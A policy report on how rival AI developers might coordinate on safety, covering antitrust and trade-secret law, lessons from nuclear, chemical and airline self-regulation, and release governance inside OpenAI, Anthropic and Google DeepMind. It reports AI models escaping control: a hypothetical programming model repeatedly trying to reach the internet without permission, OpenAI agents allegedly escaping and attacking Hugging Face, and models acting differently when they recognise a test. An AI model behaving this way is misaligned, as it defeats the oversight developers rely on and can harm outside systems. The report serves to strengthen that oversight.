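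American law is thus most relaxed about the early steps between belief and decision. Staff at rival firms can agree on causes, design tests together and warn each other of hazards, as long as each company then decides alone. But this is little help to a manager who wants to delay and fears that a competitor won't. She wants the competitor to promise to delay too, which is what the law is most likely to forbid.

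### Trade secrets and confidentiality contracts

Competition law limits what companies may agree to do, while trade secret law and private contracts limit what an employee may tell anyone, even when competition authorities would not object.

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it and it has economic value because others don't know it. The training method behind the researcher's model would almost certainly qualify. The bare fact that the model tried to go online three times might not, but the test environment that revealed this could be valuable to a competitor. A company can sue an employee who discloses a trade secret without permission, and may be able to sue the rival that uses it.

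A confidentiality contract usually covers more than trade secret law does. It may forbid an employee to discuss any unpublished work, whether or not the work is valuable, so a warning to another firm could break the contract without giving away a trade secret. The employer could then dismiss her without having to prove that the warning did harm.

The 2016 law protects an employee who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. That wouldn't cover a call to a friend at another developer, and a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken the law. The researcher might therefore be freer to tell a regulator than the person best able to check her result. A company can solve this by giving permission. Written agreements like the Forum's therefore matter more to ordinary staff than the argument over competition law, because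 no change to competition law would release them from their contracts.

### The argument over a waiver

Amodei wanted the government to remove the legal doubt about slowing down. He wrote that it would help if officials mediated talks between the companies or at least made them possible. The government would not have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver could help because cautious lawyers may stop even lawful talks if it is unclear what the law allows, and a company that slows down alone may lose ground.

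OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disagreed that the companies needed a waiver to coordinate on safety. He said on 15 September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and he gave airlines as a precedent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Altman also said there was no need to wait for an exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

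The two companies' positions conflict less than they seem to. Lehane's position is well supported if "safety matters" means tests, threats and incident reports. Amodei's essay also asked the industry to coordinate on pace, and the 2014 statement gives little assurance that this would be legal. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is a much larger request than permission for certain conversations.

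Current and former officials mostly sided with Lehane on sharing. Stanley Woodward, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, pointed to the 2014 statement and said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said competition law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security, but he thought companies didn't need to coordinate to make safe products. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

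A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The department has also reportedly considered updating its guidance. Either would reassure a company's lawyers, but neither would stop a customer from suing, because only Congress can remove that right. Amodei's waiver wouldn't stop such suits either if it came from an agency. The views of the department's antitrust division could also change, since Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead it (Legal 500, *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*, 2026).

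### Suspicion of the largest companies

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was hostile to an antitrust exemption. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said that companies asking for both new regulations and an exemption were seeking barriers to protect them from competitors. "Everyone should be deeply suspicious about this," he said, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He reasoned that regulation would make entering the market more expensive, and an exemption would let the companies already in it agree to compete less.

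Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint, accusing the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. He also has a commercial interest, because Cohere sells competing models and would prefer not to meet standards its larger rivals designed.

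There is still reason to worry that established companies could use safety standards against competitors. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a company executive who helped run one of the society's boiler safety committees had used his position to obtain an official letter suggesting that a new competitor's safety device was dangerous. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although it was a non-profit and its leaders had not known of the scheme. The three founding companies of a Standards Authority would face the same temptation each time it judged a newcomer's model.

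Hassabis's July proposal partly addressed this, as it would have exempted start-ups and given independent experts a majority on the board. Government oversight was another protection, but the companies have since dropped it. Publishing the tests and letting outsiders appeal against results would help, though developers could more easily train their models to pass published tests. Ferguson's suspicion applies less to sharing hazard reports, which puts no burden on small companies and would benefit them if they were allowed to join.

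### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this reduces the value of a subscription.

The alleged agreement was made largely in public. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to what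 they call "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself. They argue that competition encourages responsibility.

A case from the car industry gives that last argument some support. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint research programme to hold back equipment that would reduce air pollution. The companies settled without admitting the charge. If AI developers all followed one cautious timetable, they might also delay better safeguards.

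But the plaintiffs' case is difficult to make. American courts require evidence of an agreement beyond the fact that competitors acted alike, and a chief executive who praises a rival's essay hasn't necessarily promised to do anything. The July statement is also weak evidence of a conspiracy, because competitors may generally join in asking the government for a rule, even one that would limit competition. To collect damages, the subscribers would have to show that the companies slowed because of each other, and OpenAI could reply that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's test results.

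The suit may affect safety staff even before a judge decides it. It cites a statement that employees signed, which gives company lawyers a reason to tell staff not to sign similar statements. The companies did not immediately comment when the suit became public, and Legal 500 still described it as a new case in early November.

### The exemption before Congress

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a law that would let AI companies share certain information without breaching competition law. The proposal covers information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. A law would give companies more certainty than agency guidance, and it could protect them from private lawsuits as well as government ones.

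As described, though, the bill is about sharing information. It would protect the researcher's company if it reported her finding to a rival, which is probably lawful already, but it would not clearly protect two companies that agreed to delay their models. This makes it much closer to the narrow waiver Amodei asked for than to the broad exemption Koenig describes.

In mid-September a person familiar with the bill said it had become part of the annual defence bill, which gave it a better chance of passing than it would have had alone. However, Claims Journal described the chances of any AI proposal passing by the end of the year as slim.

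## What safety cooperation achieved in other industries

OpenAI's Chris Lehane cited airlines as a precedent when he defended safety work between competitors. US airlines, nuclear operators and chemical companies have run joint safety programmes for decades, long enough for researchers to measure the results. All three programmes followed disasters, but they treat members that perform badly very differently.

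### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards as well as obeying the government's. That December the electricity companies that ran nuclear plants founded the non-profit Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to protect themselves, since another accident at any plant might have led the government to close every plant. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the first detailed study of INPO, took its theme from his remark and judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

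The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill examined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 people. About a third were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest worked at other companies' plants and joined for that inspection only. An inspection took five to six weeks, two of them at the site, and covered management and training as well as equipment. INPO posted useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant.

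INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president shows all the grades to the companies' chief executives in a private room, and anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports that one chief executive called this "management by embarrassment". The meeting presents the inspectors' findings to the people who can pay for repairs, in front of the peers they most want to impress.

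At first INPO sent its inspection reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and concluded that the inspectors were softening their criticism, because chief executives were nervous about what such reports could do to them. INPO now sends a plant's report only to its owner. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists confidentiality, numerical grades and insurance rates among the reasons INPO works. The drawback is that the public can't check the grades.

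The grades also affect what a company pays for insurance. Plant owners insure their property through a company they own jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its staff may read the grades at INPO's office, and it charges less to insure plants with better grades. A company that left INPO would have to arrange equally strict oversight and would risk losing its insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners must help pay for damage to the public from an accident at someone else's plant. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, calls the law a "suicide pact" and thinks Three Mile Island made the companies notice it.

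INPO's peer pressure achieved little at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant until a regulator shut the plant. INPO can't close a plant, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can, and INPO informs it of serious problems. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported failings at Peach Bottom, where some employees slept on the job. INPO inspected again, wrote to the company and met its executives, but this had little effect in over two years. Its concerns then prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut, which stopped it from earning money. When the company proposed a plan for reopening, a panel that INPO had assembled from the industry condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms.

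### How much safer the plants became

No American nuclear plant has had a major accident since Three Mile Island, but such accidents are so rare that this is weak evidence. About 100 reactors running for 30 years give 3,000 reactor-years. If the risk were one major accident per 3,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none would still be 37 per cent.

Smaller failures, such as unplanned shutdowns, are more informative. These became less likely after 1979, and the plants that had been most prone to them improved the most, according to research that Taylor and Wolak cite. INPO's own index of safety and performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004. The plants' output also rose, from less than half of what they could have produced at full power in the early 1970s to about 91 per cent by 2010. A plant that breaks down less often sells more electricity, so much of INPO's advice probably paid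 for itself.

Taylor and Wolak think INPO was a major cause of these gains, but they also describe other causes. The NRC changed its oversight after the accident. Companies merged or handed their plants to specialists, which cut the number of operators from 45 in 1995 to 25. State regulators and new electricity markets rewarded owners for keeping their plants running. Because every company with a nuclear plant joined INPO, researchers can't compare members with non-members.

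### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so a careful company could do little to save its reputation. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

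The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but let each company choose its own targets. For example, a company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but, about a decade into the programme, had never done so.

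*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this was enough. It compared members of the association with other chemical companies, using the reports of toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government. The data covered 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including 130 association members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The study gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product, so that a member with large plants would not look dirty just because of their size.

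Members were dirtier than non-members from the start and then improved more slowly. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but the programme doesn't seem to have been the reason. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 points among members.

When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak because it depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than nonmembers. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it down.

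Later research found that membership increased pollution but reduced accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that members' plants raised their toxic pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. Because safer companies may have been more likely to join, they based this estimate on differences in membership caused by a form of regulatory pressure, which they assumed did not otherwise affect accidents. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the method.

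Self-interest may explain why the same companies, under the same codes, did better on accidents. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours, who may not know where it came from. Sharing good practice helps when managers already want the result, but it is less likely to work when a safeguard costs the company money and mainly protects other people.

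As a remedy, the programme required members from 2005 to be certified by a third party. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) compared 1,136 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. It may still have had a small effect on accidents, or reduced pollution, which they did not study. The result is a reason for caution about the White House Accord and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which both rely heavily on outside auditors.

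Members may have gained from the programme even where their plants did not improve. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major crisis, and less once the industry had a self-regulatory body. The later drop may mean that outsiders had good reason to trust the other companies, or that the programme was what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen", which made good and bad companies hard to tell apart.

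### Airlines and shared incident data

After fatal airline crashes in 1996, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years (Matthews, *A Stellar CAST*, 2007). The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) began work in 1997. Its members include airline associations, Boeing, Airbus, pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry. They study what causes crashes, choose the most useful remedies by consensus, and voluntarily commit to carrying them out.

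CAST now also uses the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) system, which pools data from aircraft flight recorders and voluntary reports from pilots and other staff, often about their own mistakes. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data and removes names before analysis. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but can't look up a rival's record, and the FAA doesn't use the pooled data to punish anyone. Without these protections, pilots who reported mistakes would be giving evidence against themselves.

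Airlines that pool data can notice patterns that each might miss alone. Suppose a fault occurs once in every 100,000 flights. An airline with 200,000 flights a year would see it twice and might blame bad luck, but across ten million flights it would appear 100 times. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* gives the example of the systems that warn pilots when flying too close to the ground. These systems have nearly eliminated one type of crash on American passenger airlines, but ASIAS, a program that pools airline data, revealed a problem with some of their alerts.

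The risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* attributes the fall to the remedies of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). NHTSA (2016), the American road safety agency, more cautiously credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". No comparison group exists, because airlines, manufacturers and the regulator all took part.

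The earlier trend gives a rough idea of what might have happened without CAST. The National Commission reports 14 or 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s and four or five by 1991, although airlines were flying ten to twenty times as much. The accident rate therefore fell by roughly 9 to 11 per cent a year. Another ten years at the same pace would have cut it by 60 to 70 per cent. But the accident rate is a different measure from the risk of death, and much of the early progress came when jets replaced propeller aircraft. If progress had slowed by the 1990s, CAST deserves more of the credit than this comparison suggests.

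The pooled data can explain little of the 83 per cent, because ASIAS started only in 2007. CAST has adopted more than 100 remedies, and only the most recent 22 came from ASIAS data. Most of the early work relied on crash investigations. Data also has to reach someone who will act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people, and investigators found that the FAA already had records of thousands of close encounters between helicopters and airliners there.

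### What could explain the different results

The table compares the three programmes on five features that might explain their results.

| Feature | Nuclear (INPO) | Chemicals (Responsible Care, 1990s) | Airlines (CAST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Higher premiums, and a regulator that can close a plant | Expulsion, never used | None from CAST, but the FAA can make a remedy compulsory |
| Shared cost of one member's accident | Joint insurance and a legal duty to contribute | Damage to the industry's reputation | Loss of passengers' trust in flying |
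| Chief executives | See every plant's grade together | Sign their own company's assessment | Not graded against each other |
| Protected reporting | Full report to the owner, anonymous lessons to the rest | Workshops on good practice | Pooled data without names |
| Agreement on causes | Common standards for running a plant | Agreed practices, but no common targets | Crash investigations and flight data |

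Three cases can't show which of five features matters most. King and Lenox suspect it is sanctions, and suggest that well-informed outsiders should impose them. The Peach Bottom case fits that view. The National Commission cites an analysis that attributes Responsible Care's results more to pressure between executives than to formal penalties, but the findings on pollution suggest this pressure was not enough.

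CAST shows that a safety programme can work without its own penalties, at least under favourable conditions. No airline wants its aircraft to crash, official investigators establish what went wrong, and many remedies cost little compared with a disaster. Members therefore argue mainly about which remedy to adopt first. They also have a reason to cooperate because the FAA, which takes part, could impose a rule if they did nothing.

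A joint safety body may also fail if it has another purpose. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while lobbying against regulations that would have raised its members' costs. An industry representative told the National Commission that the institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, though many of the same companies worked in both. INPO, by contrast, has refused to take on issues other than safety. A Standards Authority that also lobbied for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would resemble the petroleum institute more than INPO.

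### Which features AI developers have

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement gives AI developers an early form of protected reporting, but the companies choose what to report. Airline pilots can file reports themselves under rules that protect them, while AI safety researchers usually need their employer's permission to warn a rival.

Chief executives are involved too, though mostly through public statements. The White House Accord commits them to regular meetings on standards, but nobody grades their companies at those meetings. The Standards Authority could copy INPO's private session without any new law. For example, an evaluator that both Altman and Amodei trusted could show each of them how well the other's company monitors its models. Grading would require common tests, which the companies don't yet have. The evaluator would also have to keep release plans and other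 commercial information out of the session.

Sanctions are weaker. Neither the Accord nor the plan for the Authority provides any so far, and no American agency has the NRC's power to shut down an unsafe operation before an accident.

American law also doesn't make one AI developer pay for another's accident, and a developer can benefit from a rival's accident, as nuclear operators never did. A joint insurance fund could make developers share more of the cost and could charge more to those with poor safety practices. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been few large AI accidents.

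Safety staff at rival AI developers agree on why monitoring a model's written reasoning is useful, but not on what test result should stop a release. In this respect they are more like the chemical companies than the airlines, which could use crash reports to settle many of their arguments about causes.

Money and staff matter as well. INPO's budget was $99 million in 2010, about ten times the current budget of the American government's AI testing center. It has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan, according to Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. INPO matches the industry's pay so that it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect. The planned Authority would find it harder to match frontier developers' salaries.

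### Limits of the comparison

When INPO began, nuclear operators hardly competed with each other. Most sold electricity in their own regions at prices a regulator had approved, and could pass reasonable safety costs on to customers, so one operator could lend engineers to another without helping a rival. If Anthropic lent engineers to inspect OpenAI, the engineers might see training methods that would be very valuable to Anthropic. The two companies' joint tests in 2025 avoided this problem by using models that were already public.

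Competition also raises the cost of stopping. Taylor and Wolak worry about this in the parts of the United States where plants now sell electricity at market prices. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor costs $15 per megawatt-hour to run and has a fault that requires a ten-hour shutdown. At an ordinary price of $55, the shutdown costs the owner $400,000. At $3,000, the peak price in Texas in the summer of 2011, it costs almost $30 million. A manager who delays a leading AI model can face something like the second situation for months. But competition did not obviously undo INPO's work, since INPO's index kept rising from 1995 to 2004 as electricity markets were opening to competition. Shared insurance and the NRC remained in place throughout.

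Some AI hazards recur even more often than airline faults. In heavy use, for example, the imagined programming model would try to go online without permission thousands of times a day. Developers could count such events, pool the figures and check whether a remedy worked. But it is much less clear whether these events are evidence about the risk of the worst outcomes. Investigators know how a loss of separation between two aircraft can become a collision, but nobody has traced a path from small breaches of instructions to a catastrophe. A falling count might therefore only mean that developers had fixed the less dangerous problems.

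Lessons from AI incidents may also go out of date. Many American reactors are likely to run for nearly 60 years, and an improved warning system keeps working on the same type of aircraft for decades. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after the first Astra. A developer inspected on INPO's two-year cycle could have replaced its main model several times between visits, and the new model might fail in ways the old one never did. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, which an aircraft cannot do.

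Inspectors could avoid part of this problem by examining the company rather than a particular model. They could check whether monitoring covers every internal system, whether alarms reach someone with authority to stop the work, and whether managers fix the faults that staff report. These practices are likely to last from one model to the next.

None of the three industries provides a precedent for pacing. INPO pressed individual companies to close unsafe plants while the others continued to operate. CAST's airlines agreed on safer ways to fly without agreeing to reduce the number of flights.

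## Who decides inside each firm

Safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can all advise against releasing a model. The companies differ in whether anyone besides the chief executive can block a release, and in how much the board learns beforehand.

The table shows each company's published procedure. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, and the company was revising it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's comes from version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3 replaced it in February 2026 and added regular Risk Reports, so some steps may have changed. Google DeepMind's comes from version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025.

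| | OpenAI | Anthropic (version 2.2) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Its own staff, with outside evaluators for some models | Its own staff, with some outside testing | Its own staff, with some outside testing |
| Advice | Safety Advisory Group | Authors of a capability report, and reviewers inside and outside the company | Authors of a safety case |
| Veto | None for the advisers, but the board can reverse a decision | Apparently the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides jointly with the chief executive | The governance body that reviews the safety case |
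| Final decision | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same governance body |
| Appeal | Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework | Staff can report a breach anonymously to the Officer, or to directors if it concerns the Officer | None set out in the framework |
| What the board sees | Its safety committee can demand reports | The decision and the evidence, before release | Nothing specified |
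| If the launch date comes first | Leaders can decide without the advisers, but a high-risk model still needs its safeguards | No release until both have decided | No release of a model past a threshold until the body accepts the safety case |

### OpenAI's advisers and board committee

Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests and write a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads it and decides whether the model has crossed a risk threshold or needs further study. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on how it could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose alternatives. Under OpenAI's framework, the group is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which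 favours adding a condition over refusing a release.

This procedure might do little for the researcher whose model tried to contact the internet in three of 200 tasks. The thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A tendency to get around safeguards is on a secondary list of research topics, and the framework requires safeguards to withstand it only if the model is already rated "high" or "critical" in one of the three main areas. Below that level, the report could include her finding as a noteworthy observation, but nobody would have to act on it.

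The Safety Advisory Group depends on the OpenAI leaders it advises, who appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. Under the framework, the group can't "filibuster", meaning that leaders may decide without it. This rule is sensible, since a committee that could delay everything might also delay an urgent repair. But it also means the group can't get another month of tests by withholding its recommendation.

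OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk or critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Agreement among safety teams therefore has practical value, because OpenAI can't use this exception if its competitors keep comparable safeguards.

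The Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a release to be delayed. He declined to say whether it had ever needed to, because its proceedings are confidential.

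OpenAI's written rules fell behind its models in 2026. In its April 2025 framework, the company expected to update the rules before any model reached the critical level. On 7 August 2026 it decided that Astra might have reached that level, and 11 days later the update was still pending. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said a framework to codify the practice was still in progress.

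In November OpenAI wrote that decisions in its new stage-by-stage safety reviews "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear whether anyone must consult the group. OpenAI has disputed a report that it disbanded the preparedness team, so outsiders can't be certain who prepares the evidence for these reviews.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Trust

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer had more formal power than OpenAI's advisers. The Officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. The Officer's duties also included approving training and release decisions and making sure the policy had enough resources. The policy did not specify what would happen if the two disagreed, but a release probably needed approval from both, which would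 give the Officer a veto.

The post does not have to go to someone independent of the business. Jared Kaplan, who took it on in 2024, is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. As a founder, he is harder to ignore or dismiss than a mid-level safety researcher, and he understands the models. But he also has a large financial stake in the company and helps run the research he is supposed to judge, so this report classes him as a line manager with a safety duty.

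Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no direct say over a release. Its trustees own no shares in the company but can choose a majority of its directors. Under version 2.2, they received the decision and the supporting evidence before a release went ahead. If they objected, they could complain or eventually change the board, which is a slow way to influence an imminent launch. A large enough majority of shareholders can also alter the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

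Anthropic used this procedure to add a safeguard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction. OpenAI likewise reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold without direct evidence that they had. These cases show that both companies can act without conclusive evidence, but neither shows an adviser stopping a release that the chief executive wanted.

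### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind won't release a model that has reached one of its thresholds until a corporate governance body accepts the safety case. Since September 2025 the company has applied similar reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

The company has several such bodies. Chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and head of responsibility Helen King lead its Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and products against Google's principles. Co-founder Shane Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which considers the risks of very powerful future systems. Version 2 of the framework also named a Google-wide Trust and Compliance Council. The framework does not specify which council decides which case, and Google publishes no record of their votes. Because senior employees run the councils, a refusal would be one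 part of management overruling another, though a product manager might still find it hard to overturn.

Meta and xAI publish less about who decides. Under Meta's 2025 framework, senior leaders decide whether to release a model. Meta also promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical level and the company can't reduce the risk. xAI's August 2025 framework refers to "risk owners", employees responsible for particular risks. METR found conditions for halting a release in xAI's framework but none for halting development, so an xAI researcher worried about a training run would have no written rule to cite.

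### Decisions that never reached a decider

An approval procedure can fail because nobody starts it. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were experimental and running in a research environment, not under review for launch, so the attack could happen without an executive overruling the safety staff. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitoring at the time did not cover all the runs, in training or otherwise, in which models used tools.

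The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes the more serious charge that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

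No court has tested these allegations. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out his company for a problem every major AI developer has found. The remedy also depends on whether OpenAI "ignored" the signs or "missed" them. If staff saw the signs and managers dismissed them, the safety team needs more authority. If nobody saw them, a veto would have changed nothing, and the team needs better monitoring.

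Even a company's board, its highest formal authority, may be unable to enforce a decision it has the legal right to make. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, after investors objected and most employees threatened to leave. The board could not run the company without the people who supported him.

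### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk into three lines. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) applies this model to AI developers. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, who are responsible for its risks. The second is specialists who set rules, give advice and check the first line's work. The third is internal audit, which checks both and reports to the board.

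For the imagined programming model, the product team would have to fix the sandbox. The safety team would set the acceptable rate of unauthorised attempts and check the fix. An auditor would later examine whether the safety team had checked the fix and whether the release documents described the problem fairly.

Schuett argues that separating the people who do the work (the first line) from those who check it (the second line) can expose gaps, such as a risk that two teams each assume the other is handling. It also makes line managers answerable for safety, so they can't treat it as the safety team's problem. The division is harder to apply at an AI developer, because the same researcher may train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then test whether it does. She would be doing first-line work and checking it herself as the second line.

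After the financial crisis, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that banks' three lines of defence had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. A developer could copy the structure and have the same problem if its product managers outranked its safety staff. The model is useful for finding missing responsibilities, but it doesn't give anyone a veto.

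### An internal audit that reports to the board

In a second paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argues specifically for the third line. Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board instead of the executives they examine. They would check whether the developer's safety procedures work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

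At WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, the head of internal audit could bypass the chief financial officer because her job gave her a recognised route to the directors. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, who held that post, found that the company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. The chief financial officer asked her to postpone her review. She went to the board's audit committee, and the company dismissed him soon afterwards.

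But the fraud was several years old by then, and auditors usually review decisions after they have been made. Auditing also works best with clear rules. An accountant can show that an entry breaks an accounting standard, whereas an AI auditor would often have to judge whether a test was good enough without an agreed standard. A company could pass its audit by following a weak procedure exactly.

Cost and friction are smaller objections for companies this large. The shortage of qualified people is a bigger one, because a good auditor would need to understand frontier models and be willing not to build them. The White House Accord's internal teams and board committees resemble this design, but the Accord does not make the teams independent of management.

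### An independent technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to earth in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked for photographs of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers cancelled the requests. Foam had come off on earlier flights without disaster, and NASA had gradually begun to treat it as a maintenance problem.

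The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought NASA's engineers and safety staff were too dependent on the shuttle programme. The programme controlled the schedule, the budget and the decision to waive a technical requirement. The board recommended an independent authority that would:

- set the technical standards
- be the only body able to waive them
- decide which events counted as anomalies
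- verify that the shuttle was ready to launch.

NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

Under this arrangement, a product manager at an AI developer would still choose what to build and when to sell it, but she could not release a model that failed a requirement, or decide that an odd result was a fault in the test. If the requirement were at most one unauthorised attempt per 1,000 tasks, the programming model would fail at 15 per 1,000. The manager would have to fix it or ask the authority for a waiver, which would record who accepted the risk and why. This is the most direct remedy for advice that does not reach the launch meeting.

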